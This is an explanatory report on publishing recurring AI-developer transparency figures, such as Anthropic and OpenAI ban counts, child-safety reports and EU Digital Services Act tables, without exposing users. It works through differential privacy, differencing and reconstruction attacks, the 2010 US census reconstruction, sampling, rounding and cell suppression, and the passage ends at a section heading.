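# How AI developers can publish recurring transparency statistics without exposing their users

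## What AI developers report regularly, and what privacy means for a published number

A transparency report is a recurring public statement in which a company gives figures on how people use its service and what it does about abuse. AI developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, now publish several of these a year. The figures let outsiders see whether a developer enforces its own rules and how often it reverses its decisions. Because the figures come from records about people, some of whom want those records kept private, developers publish totals rather than the records. That is usually enough protection for one total about a large group, but it may not be for a series of totals about the same group.

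*Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-specialists (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018), gives an invented example. In March, a professor writes that a university's freshman class has 3,005 students, 202 of them from families earning over $350,000 a year. In April, a colleague writes that the class has 3,004 students, 201 of them from such families. Neither statement identifies anyone, but comparing them shows that one student left and that this student's family earns over $350,000. A reader who asks around and hears that a student named John dropped out at the end of March then knows his family's income bracket.

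The same thing can happen with accounts. Suppose a developer publishes a table every quarter showing how many accounts it has in a small country and how many of those its software has flagged for conversations about self-harm. One quarter the table shows 3,005 accounts, 202 of them flagged, and the next quarter it shows 3,004 and 201. Anyone who knows whose account closed in between can infer that it had been flagged. In a big country, thousands of people join and leave each quarter, which hides any one person's effect on the totals, so the risk is mostly in detailed tables with small numbers.

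Averages have the same weakness. OpenDP, a project that builds open-source privacy software, uses a class of 40 with an average grade of 90. One student drops the class and the average rises to 91. The grades added up to 40 × 90 = 3,600 before and 39 × 91 = 3,549 after, so the missing student had a 51. (This assumes exact averages. If the teacher had rounded both to whole numbers, the answer could be off by almost 40 points either way.)

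### What developers publish now

Anthropic has the longer-running public series on account enforcement of the two. When it opened its Transparency Hub, a web page of policies and statistics, it promised periodic figures on banned accounts, appeals, overturned bans, child-safety reports and government requests for data (Anthropic, 2025). It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million for the second half (Anthropic, 2026). For the first half of 2026 it reported 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026).

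| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

The hub gives no reason for the jump. The four rows also may not be directly comparable. The first two editions mention only violations of the Usage Policy as grounds for a ban, while the later two add breaches of the consumer and commercial terms and of the policy on supported countries, so the later counts may include bans that the earlier ones left out.

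These four rows pose very little privacy risk. Each row counts what happened in a separate six-month period, so subtracting one from another doesn't single out any user. Anthropic also rounds the number of bans to the nearest ten thousand or hundred thousand.

The child-safety figures on the same page are exact. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026. It splits them into 12,614 from matching uploads against fingerprints of known images, 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images, and 193 others, such as reports of grooming. These categories add up to 14,825, so a reader can work out that 254 reports have no published category. Nobody can learn from that number who is behind the reports. If the remainder had been 1, the same subtraction would have given readers a figure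 Anthropic never chose to publish, about a single report.

OpenAI's half-yearly *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the same six months. OpenAI also gives exact figures in its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), which lists 1,633,986 requests from users in 2024 to see their own data, and 534 refusals. Both companies count government requests for user data, and these numbers can be very small. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over data on one account in response to emergency requests.

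Usage statistics come out on their own schedules. OpenAI publishes quarterly Signals figures on ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Insights cover what people discuss with Claude. Most incident reports are case studies, such as those in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes misuse operations across seven areas of harm. Some laws now also require developers to report serious incidents, and laws in the European Union and California require them to publish summaries of their models' training data.

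### What the Digital Services Act requires

Much of the detail comes from European law. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on how online services moderate content, contains a reporting duty in Article 15, whose text Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces. Every online intermediary above the size of a small enterprise must publish a machine-readable report at least once a year. It has to give:

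- the number of orders from national authorities, by country and by type of illegal content, with the median time the provider took to act;
- for services that host content, the number of notices about illegal content, by type;
- the measures the provider took on its own initiative, by type of violation, by detection method and by type of restriction;
- the number of complaints, and how many decisions the provider reversed;
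- the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated moderation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) turns this list into fixed spreadsheets with fine-grained rows. "Self-harm", for instance, is split into self-mutilation, suicide, content promoting eating disorders, and a remainder. To report government orders, the provider adds a set of rows for each country that sent one. So if a country sends only one order, about one type of content, the spreadsheet will have a row with a 1 in it, next to a "median" time that is how long that order took.

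The regulation also lets a provider correct errors in an old report by publishing a new version, but every version must stay online for at least five years. That makes sense for accountability. It also means that if a provider moves one misfiled notice from one row to another, the public can compare the two versions and see which row lost a case and which gained it.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that fall within the law's scope, from May to December 2025. Anthropic says that the official template does not always suit a service like Claude, and that it filled in what it reasonably could. The report covers Anthropic's own detection systems and also web addresses that a third-party search provider blocked at Anthropic's direction. The first full-year report under the common format will cover 2026 and is due within two months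 of the year's end.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of custom chatbots, the developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. OpenAI received no orders from EU authorities under Article 15 in 2025, and it reports zeros as zeros. Its one small privacy measure for notices is to replace the median handling time with "N/A" when a category had only one notice. This hides how long the case took but still reveals that there was one, because "N/A" in that column means a single notice.

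ChatGPT will soon have to publish transparency reports every six months instead of every year, which will double the number of tables about many of the same people. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the six-month schedule applies to very large platforms and search engines. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts ChatGPT search at about 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* states that ChatGPT was placed in the top tier on 31 August and that the extra duties apply by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, list transparency reporting among the duties that will now apply to the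 search function.

The tables can also be compared with the European Commission's public database of anonymised "statements of reasons", the explanations that hosting services give users when they remove or restrict content. The database's categories now match those of the spreadsheets. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) welcomes this because people can check one source against the other, but the matching categories help people who want to subtract one source from the other just as much.

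### Privacy, business secrets and tips for abusers

A developer may have several reasons for withholding a figure, and it is easy to call them all privacy even though some are not. Withholding the fact that a particular person's account triggered a child-safety report is a matter of privacy, because that fact is about a user.

The number of paying customers is a business secret, and a developer may have a good commercial reason to withhold such a figure. Users' privacy does not justify withholding it, however. Removing one person from a count of 185.6 million search users makes no difference that a reader could notice, so publishing the count exposes no user.

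Publishing error rates could help people misuse the system, which is a separate concern from privacy. If a developer's software misses a third of phishing attempts, phishers would benefit from knowing that, and even more from knowing which attempts it misses. Withholding the details may be wise, although Article 15 requires some indication of accuracy. The methods in the rest of this section don't address this concern, because noise that hides one account in a count barely changes the miss rate of a large system.

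Some harms to people also fall outside the privacy claim. In another example from Nissim and colleagues, Ellen knows that her friend John drinks several glasses of red wine with dinner. She reads a study linking red wine to a cancer and concludes that he is at higher risk. That is unpleasant for John, but she would have concluded the same if he hadn't taken part in the study. Likewise, if a developer reports that most of the accounts it banned in some country were running scams, honest users there may come under suspicion whether or not their own accounts were in the data, and the developer could prevent that kind of inference only by publishing nothing useful.

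### Differential privacy, worked through on one count

A privacy breach is whatever a reader can learn about a person because that person's record was in the data. Whether one has occurred depends on how the output was calculated from the records, and Nissim and colleagues stress that nobody can judge this from the published number alone. A school might publish a "representative" grade average of 3.5 that is really the average of the alphabetically first student, which exposes that student's grades even though the number looks harmless. If another school announces that "John Smith, fourteen, has a 3.1" but built the sentence from the most common first name, the most common surname and two averages, a real John Smith who enrols next week has lost no privacy.

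Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, turns this into a mathematical condition. Call the calculation M, and let it include a random step. Take any two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them has one extra unit in it. The unit might be a message, a conversation, a person's whole record or an organisation; here it is one account. M is differentially private, with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if for every such pair, in either order, and for every set S of possible outputs:

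Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With δ set to zero for now, the condition limits the factor by which including John's account can make any published result more likely. At ε = 0, including his account cannot change the probability of any result. This gives perfect privacy, but it makes the statistic useless because the same must hold for every other account. The factor is at most about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 at ε = 1. Nissim and colleagues suggest values of ε between 0.001 and 1 as a rule of thumb.

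An exact count cannot meet this condition. If John's account is one of 202 flagged accounts, the chance of publishing "202" is 100% with his account and 0% without it, and no finite ε allows that ratio. So the publisher has to add random noise.

The amount of noise to add depends on the figure's sensitivity, which is the most that one unit can change it. A count of accounts has a sensitivity of 1 when the unit is an account. If the developer wanted to protect whole people, and one person could hold up to five accounts, the sensitivity would be 5.

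The standard way to protect a single count is to add Laplace noise, a random number x whose probability density is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). The publisher sets b to the sensitivity divided by ε. With a sensitivity of 1 and ε = 0.5, b is 2. The published figure is then off by 2 on average and is within 6 of the true count 95% of the time.

Suppose the developer publishes 204. If the true count is 202, the noise was 2, which has a density proportional to e^(−2/2). If John's account isn't there and the true count is 201, the noise was 3, which has a density proportional to e^(−3/2). The first density is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the second. For any published figure, this ratio stays between e^(−0.5) and e^0.5, because changing the true count by one changes the exponent by at most 0.5.

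Suppose a reader would put the chance that John's account was flagged at 50% if the statistic were calculated without his data. Nissim and colleagues calculate that including his data could raise that estimate to at most 62.25% when ε = 0.5. A 1% estimate could rise to 1.64%. John's protection is imperfect, but the release gives the reader only weak evidence about him.

The loss of accuracy depends almost entirely on the size of the count. An error of 6 is 3% of the 193 miscellaneous child-safety reports in Anthropic's latest edition and six times a count of one, but it is negligible for 11.4 million bans. Anthropic's rounding can already move the ban figure by up to 50,000. Rounding carries no formal privacy guarantee, because a single account can still change the published figure when the total is near a rounding boundary.

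Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure. A publisher that released each person's full record with probability one in a million would satisfy the formula with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001. Among 11.4 million accounts, it would expose about eleven. A sensible δ is therefore far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

The reason to tolerate any δ is that it permits Gaussian noise, which follows the familiar bell curve. For ε below 1, a standard deviation of

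sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

is enough. For the count of 202, with ε = 0.5 and δ at one in a million, this comes to 10.6. Laplace noise has a standard deviation of only 2.8, so for one count the Gaussian is a bad deal. It pays off when one account can affect many figures at once. If John's account can add 1 to each of a hundred figures, Laplace noise must scale with the sum of those changes, 100, and its standard deviation rises to 283. Gaussian noise scales with the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 10, and needs only 106.

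### When privacy losses add up

Noise protects users less when the developer publishes the count repeatedly. In the university example, noise turns March's 202 into 204 and April's 201 into 199, and a reader learns nothing useful about John from the difference of 5. But a reader who collects enough noisy counts can average them, which cancels out most of the noise. If the 202 flagged accounts stay the same for ten releases, the average of the ten published counts has a standard deviation of 0.9.

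The rule for this is called basic composition. If one release has parameters ε₁ and δ₁ and another release about the same people has ε₂ and δ₂, the two together satisfy differential privacy with ε₁ + ε₂ and δ₁ + δ₂. Two releases at ε = 0.5 each add up to ε = 1, which raises the limit on how far the 50% suspicion about John can grow from 62% to 73%. Four releases add up to ε = 2 and raise the limit to 88%. After ten, it is over 99%, which is practically no protection. These are worst cases, and a real reader may learn much less, but the publisher can no longer promise that.

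The developer could decide in advance to limit the total ε of ten releases to 0.5. Each release then gets ε = 0.05, b rises to 20, and the range that the error stays within 19 times out of 20 grows from ±6 to ±60. An error of 60 is large for a count of 202 but still negligible for a count in the millions.

The ε values of releases about different people do not add up in this way. Say the developer publishes flagged accounts for each of the 27 EU countries, and assigns every account to one country using only that account's own record. John's account can affect only one of the 27 figures, so if each has ε = 0.5, the guarantee for the whole table is 0.5, not 13.5. Adding a separately calculated EU total, also with ε = 0.5, would bring it to 1, because John's account can affect that figure too. The developer can avoid this increase by summing the 27 noisy figures instead, because arithmetic on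 numbers that are already public reveals nothing new. This total is noisier, with a standard deviation of about 15.

Two releases that cover different periods can still count the same person. If Anthropic publishes its bans every half-year, a person who loses one account in May can open another and lose it in September, and an account whose ban Anthropic overturned in spring can be banned again in autumn. The two periods therefore overlap slightly under a guarantee that protects accounts, and may overlap a good deal under one that protects people.

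Different reports can also cover the same user. An EU user whom Anthropic banned in October 2025 could be counted in both the hub's 1.45 million and the Digital Services Act spreadsheet for May to December. The sum of ε values therefore has to include everything a developer publishes about that user, whichever team publishes it or law requires it. An exact figure has no finite ε, so including one means the sum is no longer finite. If a developer adds noise to its quarterly count but files the exact count for the same accounts in a public spreadsheet, the noise protects nobody in that count.

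## How individual records are recovered from repeated tables

Most transparency reports contain exact or rounded counts with no added noise. Subtraction, as in the university example, is only the simplest way to recover a fact about one person from such tables.

### Subtracting one release from the next

Suppose a developer publishes a running total of the accounts it has banned in a small country since January, and updates it every month. A reader can subtract the previous month's total from the latest one to find how many accounts the developer banned in between.

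| Reason for ban | January to May | January to June | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Malware | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Weapons | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 60 | 61 | 1 |

The developer banned only one account in June, for a weapons violation. If a man in that country complained online in June about losing his account, his readers can now work out why. Statisticians call it differencing when someone subtracts one published table from another to isolate a record. A rule against publishing counts below five would not have protected him, because the smallest number the developer published was 7.

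The UK's Government Analysis Function, which writes guidance for government statisticians, warns that successive monthly or quarterly releases may change so little that people become easier to identify. It recommends keeping a log of past releases so analysts can check a new table against what is already public.

The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health's *Managing data disclosure risks in public reports and dashboards* lists rolling totals as a differencing risk too, although they look safer because old cases drop out as new ones come in. Suppose there were 14 weapons bans in the twelve months to the end of May and 15 in the twelve months to the end of June. The rise of 1 equals this June's bans minus last June's. A reader who sees in an old report that last June's figure was 0 can work out that this June's was 1.

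Changes to categories have the same effect. In an example from sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, a chapter of a handbook for statistical offices, one table shows six men working under 20 hours a week and another shows seven working under 25. So one man works between 20 and 24 hours, a group neither table lists separately. Readers can make the same comparison if a developer improves its definition of "cyber misuse" and reissues an earlier period's figures under the new definition.

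### Corrections to old figures

Statistical offices routinely correct their published figures. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), for instance, issues some figures as provisional and replaces them on a date it announces in advance. Successful appeals are an obvious reason for an AI developer to revise its figures too.

Suppose the developer in the small country reports 8 weapons bans for January to June. In September it reverses one of them on appeal and reissues the table with a 7 and every other row unchanged. If one user there has posted about getting their account back, anyone who compares the two versions learns that the developer had suspected this user of seeking help with weapons. Taking down the old table doesn't help if someone has saved it, and the EU rules require it to stay online anyway.

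A developer can instead leave the old count unchanged and report reversals separately, in the period when they happen. Anthropic does this with a single worldwide figure, but a table of reversals by country and reason would make individual records recoverable again.

Noise protects a correction only if the publisher treats the correction as a new release about the same people, with its own ε. If the publisher reuses the old noise, subtracting the two published figures reveals the exact change. For example, with noise of +2, true counts of 8 and 7 are published as 10 and 9, which still differ by exactly 1.

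### Working out a withheld cell

Many publishers withhold small counts, which statisticians call suppression. Here a developer has withheld one cell because it was below five.

| Reason for ban | Free plan | Paid plan | Business plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 120 | 34 | 11 | 165 |
| Weapons | 22 | withheld | 6 | 31 |
| Malware | 48 | 17 | 8 | 73 |
| Total | 190 | 54 | 25 | 269 |

Readers can find the missing number by subtraction, since 31 − 22 − 6 = 3. To prevent this, the developer has to withhold other cells that are harmless in themselves, which is called secondary suppression. If it withholds just the 6, the paid-plan column still gives 54 − 34 − 17 = 3, so it also has to withhold the malware counts for the paid and business plans. With four of the nine cells withheld, readers can tell from the totals only that the missing number lies between 0 and 9.

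In large tables, suppression can withhold most of the cells. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds over 60% of the more than 3.6 million cells in its quarterly count of jobs and wages, according to *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025). Even then, the method protects only against attackers whose calculations are limited to adding, subtracting and multiplying by constants.

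Recurring reports make suppression harder still. Suppose the developer reports 6, 5 and 7 weapons bans on paid plans for the first, third and fourth quarters, withholds the second-quarter figure, and then publishes an annual total of 21. Readers can subtract to find that the withheld figure was 3. As sdcTools notes, a cell that needs protection in one table needs it in every linked table, so whoever prepares the annual report has to know which quarterly figures were withheld.

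### Intersecting two anonymised releases

Some publishers release individual records with the identifying details blurred. A common standard, k-anonymity, requires each person's blurred details to match those of at least k − 1 others. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) examines what happens when two such releases cover the same person.

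In their example, Alice is 28 and has visited two hospitals in her city. Her age and postcode fit four records in one hospital's data and six in the other's. AIDS is the only condition that appears in both groups, so an employer who knows about both visits learns that she has it.

The same can happen with misuse data. Suppose a developer flags Maria's account in March. It publishes that month's flags in an enforcement report, grouped by city and age, and again in a research paper, grouped by country, plan and year of joining. Maria belongs to both of these groups:

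| Reason for flag | Lisbon, aged 25–29 | Portugal, paid plan, joined 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2 | 0 |
| Malware | 1 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 2 |
| Harassment | 0 | 3 |
| Weapons | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

A colleague who knows these details about Maria, and that the developer flagged her account, can rule out every reason missing from either column, which leaves only self-harm.

Ganta and colleagues tested the attack on two census datasets, treating occupation as the secret. From each dataset they drew two random subsets with 5,000 people in common and anonymised the subsets separately. With k = 5, the attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one dataset and about 60% in the other. It narrowed the possibilities to four occupations or fewer for over 60% and about 95% of them, respectively.

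These results are for people whom the attacker knows to be in both releases and can place in the right group. Larger groups reduced the leakage. Stricter versions of k-anonymity, which require a variety of occupations within each group, also leaked less, but they didn't stop the leakage and they needed very large groups. One of them raised the average group size in the larger dataset from 45 people to about 450.

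### Solving many totals at once

An attacker can also treat each published total as an equation. Suppose four people share a company account, and an administrator's dashboard shows several breakdowns of how many of them the developer's software has flagged.

| Group | Members | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the phone app | Ana, Ben, Cleo | 2 |
| Joined before 2025 | Ana, Ben, Dan | 1 |
| Works in sales | Ana, Cleo, Dan | 2 |
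| Uses voice mode | Ben, Cleo, Dan | 1 |

No single row identifies anyone, because each leaves three possibilities. But the four counts add up to 6, and each person appears in three of the rows, so the software flagged 6 ÷ 3 = 2 people. The first row contains two flagged people, so Dan, who isn't in that row, wasn't flagged. The second row contains only one, so Cleo, who is missing from it, must be the other. The same reasoning applied to the remaining two rows shows that Ben wasn't flagged and Ana was.

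Errors in the totals make this harder, and in 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved how large the errors have to be to prevent it. Their model is a database that holds a 0 or a 1 for each of n people, where a 1 might mean a flagged account. An attacker can ask how many 1s are in any group of people, and each answer may be off by up to E.

If every published count is within E of the true count, an attacker who can ask about every possible group gets at most 4E people wrong. The attacker only needs to find a list of 0s and 1s that fits every answer to within E. Let w be the number of people who are really 1s but appear as 0s on that list. One question covered exactly these people. Its true answer was w, so the published answer was at least w − E. The list gives 0 for the same group and must be within E of the published answer, so w can be at most 2E. The same argument limits the mistakes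 in the other direction to 2E. With 1,000 accounts and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 right.

Nobody can ask about all 2^1,000 groups, so Dinur and Nissim also proved a version for attackers with realistic computing power. An attacker can recover nearly all the records by asking about n × (log n)² questions about random groups, provided the errors stay well below √n. For 10,000 accounts, that is one to two million questions, with errors well below 100. Later proofs reduced the number of questions to about n.

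The theorem applies to every method of protection because the proof doesn't depend on where the errors come from. Rounding, swapping records and adding noise all fail if the publisher answers enough questions accurately enough, so the publisher has to answer fewer questions or accept bigger errors. Differential privacy is subject to the same limit. If one account can affect n different counts, the Gaussian noise needed to keep a fixed overall guarantee grows in proportion to √n, the level at which the attack stops working.

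*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that the theorem doesn't mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed. Real tables don't describe random groups, and the attacker has to know who is in each group. A developer's quarterly tables also contain answers to a few hundred questions, not a million.

### The 2010 census

The best evidence on real tables comes from the US Census Bureau's attack on its own 2010 census. According to the review *Anonymization*, this is the only documented attack of its kind to succeed against real statistics that a publisher chose in advance.

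The U.S. Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census in 180 sets of tables. Many of the statistics were for single census blocks, some of which had only one resident. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the table sets, which break the population down by sex, age, race and ethnicity. These contain about 5 billion independent figures on 309 million people, or about 16 per person.

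A reader can work out the records for some blocks without a computer. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, a table of race shows a single resident, who is White, another table shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he isn't Hispanic. Together they give a full record that no single table contained. For larger blocks, the researchers used software to search for whole-number solutions to all the equations at once. In a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of 16 records fits the tables. It includes one man aged 67 to 69, who is White, so a neighbour who knew his age could look up his race.

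In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits the published tables, if most adult ages are grouped into bands such as 30 to 34. An attacker can identify these blocks from the public tables alone, and so knows which recovered records are certain. When the researchers left out two of the 34 table sets, the number of people in such blocks fell by 14 million, to 83 million.

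Before making the tables, the Bureau had swapped some households between areas to protect them, so the recovered records differed slightly from the original census answers. When Abowd and colleagues compared their full reconstruction with those answers, 46.6% of the records matched on everything including exact age, and 91.9% matched when they used the age bands.

To put names to the records, the researchers used commercial databases from around 2010 that listed names, addresses, sex and birth dates. They linked 166 million people to a reconstructed record, and the record gave the correct race and ethnicity for 68 million of them, or 41%. They then repeated the linking with everyone's block, sex and age taken from the census itself, to simulate an attacker with perfect information on those three details. This produced 268 million links, of which 208.5 million were correct.

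### How much of this was chance?

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with guessing. They were responding to an earlier account of the experiment, which gave an exact match rate of 46.48%. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, and found that a randomly chosen age and sex matched somebody on the block 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right in 77.8% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's 46.48%.

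They also noticed that the Bureau's match rate was higher in large blocks than in small ones, although reconstruction should work best in small blocks. A guess is more likely to match someone by chance when a block has more people.

Abowd and colleagues reply that match rates are misleading unless each real person counts as a match only once. But they accept part of the objection. With the commercial data, guessing the most common race and ethnicity on the block gives 76 million correct answers, more than the 68 million from the reconstruction.

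Their main reply is that the totals are the wrong test, because they include guesses that a stranger could make from the neighbours' answers alone. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* makes the same point against the Bureau, arguing that census data are meant to support such guesses. A fair test must therefore examine people who differ from their neighbours.

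The Bureau's researchers identified 3.4 million such people, each the only person of their sex and age band on a block where only one set of records fits the tables. With perfect information on block, sex and age, the attack assigned a race and ethnicity to 2.4 million of them and was right 95% of the time. Guessing the most common answer was right 2.5% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's population was right 20% of the time.

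That gap is hard to explain by chance. But Ruggles and Van Riper's objection still holds for people who resemble their neighbours, and the figure of 68 million is a poor measure of how much privacy people lost.

In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) separately objects that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables. This is a good argument against claims to reconstruct exact ages, since a man in the 30-to-34 band could often be any of five ages. It doesn't apply to the 97 million people whose records have only one solution when ages are grouped into bands.

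*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, reports that nobody has documented an outsider using census data to reveal a particular person's answers. Ruggles and Van Riper add that age and race are easy to find elsewhere. That offers less reassurance about misuse statistics, because no public register lists who has talked to a chatbot about suicide. But developers publish far fewer than 16 figures per user, so nobody is likely to reconstruct a whole user database from them. The one-person block in Yankton is the closer parallel, because a misuse table for a small country can easily have a row with only one account.

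The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, but in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce banned added noise from the Bureau's statistics and told it to prefer broader categories. The 2010 tables already grouped most adult ages into bands. Desfontaines predicts in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that future releases will be either useless or unsafe.

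### Does a fresh random sample help?

A common defence is to draw a new random sample of accounts for each release, so that subtracting one release from another compares two different sets of people. Whether this works depends largely on the sample size. Suppose 202 accounts are flagged, and every quarter the developer samples a share of all accounts, counts the flagged ones and scales up the result. The table shows the standard deviation of the published count and the chance that a particular account is sampled at least once in five years.

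| Share sampled | Standard deviation | Sampled at least once in 20 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 141 | 18% |
| 10% | 43 | 88% |
| 50% | 14 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 5 | over 99.9% |

With a 1% sample, one person's departure cannot be detected from the total, and the chance that the same person is in two given samples is 1 in 10,000. But the sample also gives a nearly useless estimate of a count this small. With a 90% sample, the estimate is good, but most people are in both samples, so subtraction works almost as well as before.

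Even a small sample does not protect the people in it. If the developer flags only one account in some row of the table, and that account is sampled, the row reveals it. In the terms of differential privacy, a 1% sample without noise has ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, because there is a 99% chance that the output is the same as it would have been without a given account. That δ is far too large, because about 114,000 of 11.4 million accounts are sampled each time and have no protection.

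Sampling also protects long-lived accounts less as more tables are published, because the samples can be combined. If the same 202 accounts stay flagged for 20 quarters, averaging the quarterly estimates from 10% samples cuts the standard deviation of the estimated count from 43 to under 10. Sampling conversations rather than accounts is worse for heavy users, because someone who has 300 conversations in a quarter has a 95% chance that at least one of them enters a 1% sample.

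Sampling protects users much better when combined with noise. If a release has a guarantee of ε on the sample, and the developer independently includes each account with probability q, the guarantee for all accounts becomes ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). With ε = 0.5 and a 1% sample, that is about 0.0065. This holds only if the attacker doesn't know who is in the sample.

Attackers sometimes know that a particular person is in the data. Survey statisticians call this "response knowledge", and the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* treats it as a separate risk, since someone may know privately that a neighbour took part. The hospital attack on Alice also depended on it. Ganta and colleagues used random subsets in their experiments, but this didn't protect people the attacker knew were in both subsets.

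Drawing a fresh sample each time can protect people less against such an attacker than counting the same people every time. Suppose the four counts for Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan came from four quarterly samples of three people each. If their administrator knew who was in each sample, the same arithmetic would expose all four people. If the developer had instead counted all four every quarter, the administrator would have seen "2" four times and learned nothing more from the repeats.

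*Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates* (Zhang, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for averages and similar statistics with Gaussian noise. Repeating a question about the same people only lets the attacker average out noise. If the developer splits a fixed ε equally among the releases by basic composition, each release gets so much noisier that averaging doesn't make up for it. The attacker can learn something new only when the question or the set of people changes, and a fresh sample changes the set of people every time. A developer that relies on sampling therefore has to keep the selection secret, which rules out predictable choices such as every account whose number ends in 7.

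## How statistical agencies protect recurring publications

Statistical agencies publish tables about the same people and businesses month after month, so they had to deal with these attacks long before AI developers did. Some of their methods leave detail out, and others add noise. A method that hides someone well in one table may fail after ten have been published, because readers can compare them.

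### Broader categories and rounding

Coarsening means publishing less detailed data, such as ages in ten-year bands, regions instead of towns, or counts rounded to the nearest ten. US agencies have generally combined it with other methods, according to PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*.

Rounding still protects a count well after repeated publication if the count doesn't change. Suppose a developer has banned 62 accounts in a small country since January and bans nobody else. It publishes 60 every month, so readers learn nothing more from later reports than they did from the first.

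An outsider can learn more about a rounded count by pushing it across a rounding boundary. A published 60 means that the true count is between 55 and 64. Suppose someone gets five of their own accounts banned before the next release. If the figure rises to 70, the count without those five was at least 60, and if the figure stays at 60, the count was below 60. By repeating this with suitable numbers of accounts, the attacker can find the exact count in four releases, as long as the developer bans nobody else counted in that figure in the meantime. This is easier to do to a chatbot developer's statistics than to a census, because anyone can open chatbot accounts.

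A publisher can also round at random. For example, it might round 62 to 60 with 80% probability and to 70 with 20% probability, so that the published value averages 62. But if it rounds the same count again every month, a reader can average ten releases and get an estimate with a standard deviation of only 1.3. The publisher therefore has to round once and keep the result for as long as the count covers the same people.

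Broader categories also have to stay the same from one release to the next, since otherwise readers can subtract one set of bands from another. Their main drawback is that they hide information about small groups. If a developer merges Malta with Italy, the combined row is much safer every quarter, but readers can't see how the developer enforces its rules in Malta.

### Withholding the same cells every time

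Suppression works best when the publisher withholds the same cells in every release. A developer might publish a running total of bans each month and withhold every count below five, plus enough other cells that readers can't work out the withheld counts by subtraction within the table.

| Reason for ban | January to May | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 41 | 41 |
| Malware | 12 | withheld |
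| Weapons | withheld | 5 |
| Self-harm | withheld | withheld |
| Total | 60 | 61 |

A reader can work out the missing numbers by comparing the two columns, but not from either column alone. In May, the two withheld counts added up to 7, and both were below five, so one was 3 and the other was 4. The total rose by only one in June, when weapons bans reached 5, so weapons bans must have been at 4 in May and self-harm bans at 3. The one account banned in June was therefore a weapons case, and the malware count must still be 12.

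If the developer had kept withholding the weapons and self-harm rows in June, readers would have known only that the new ban was for one of the two. The weapons row therefore has to stay hidden even after its count reaches five.

This makes suppression hide more of the table as a series goes on. If each cell has a 10% chance of needing protection in any one release, independently of the other releases, and the publisher keeps hiding each cell once it has needed protection, about 65% of the table is missing by the tenth release. Real tables lose less, because the same cells tend to be small every time.

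A minimum count also isn't enough for statistics about businesses, because one large company can dominate a total. Suppose three companies send a developer 900, 60 and 40 million requests in a month, and the developer publishes the total of 1,000 million. The second-largest company can subtract its own 60 million and learn that the largest sent at most 940 million, which is within 5% of the true figure. To prevent this, agencies often use a "p-percent rule", which withholds a total if all the contributions except the two largest add up to less than p% of the largest. With p at 10, an agency would withhold this total, because 40 million is less than 90 million.

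### The same noise for the same group

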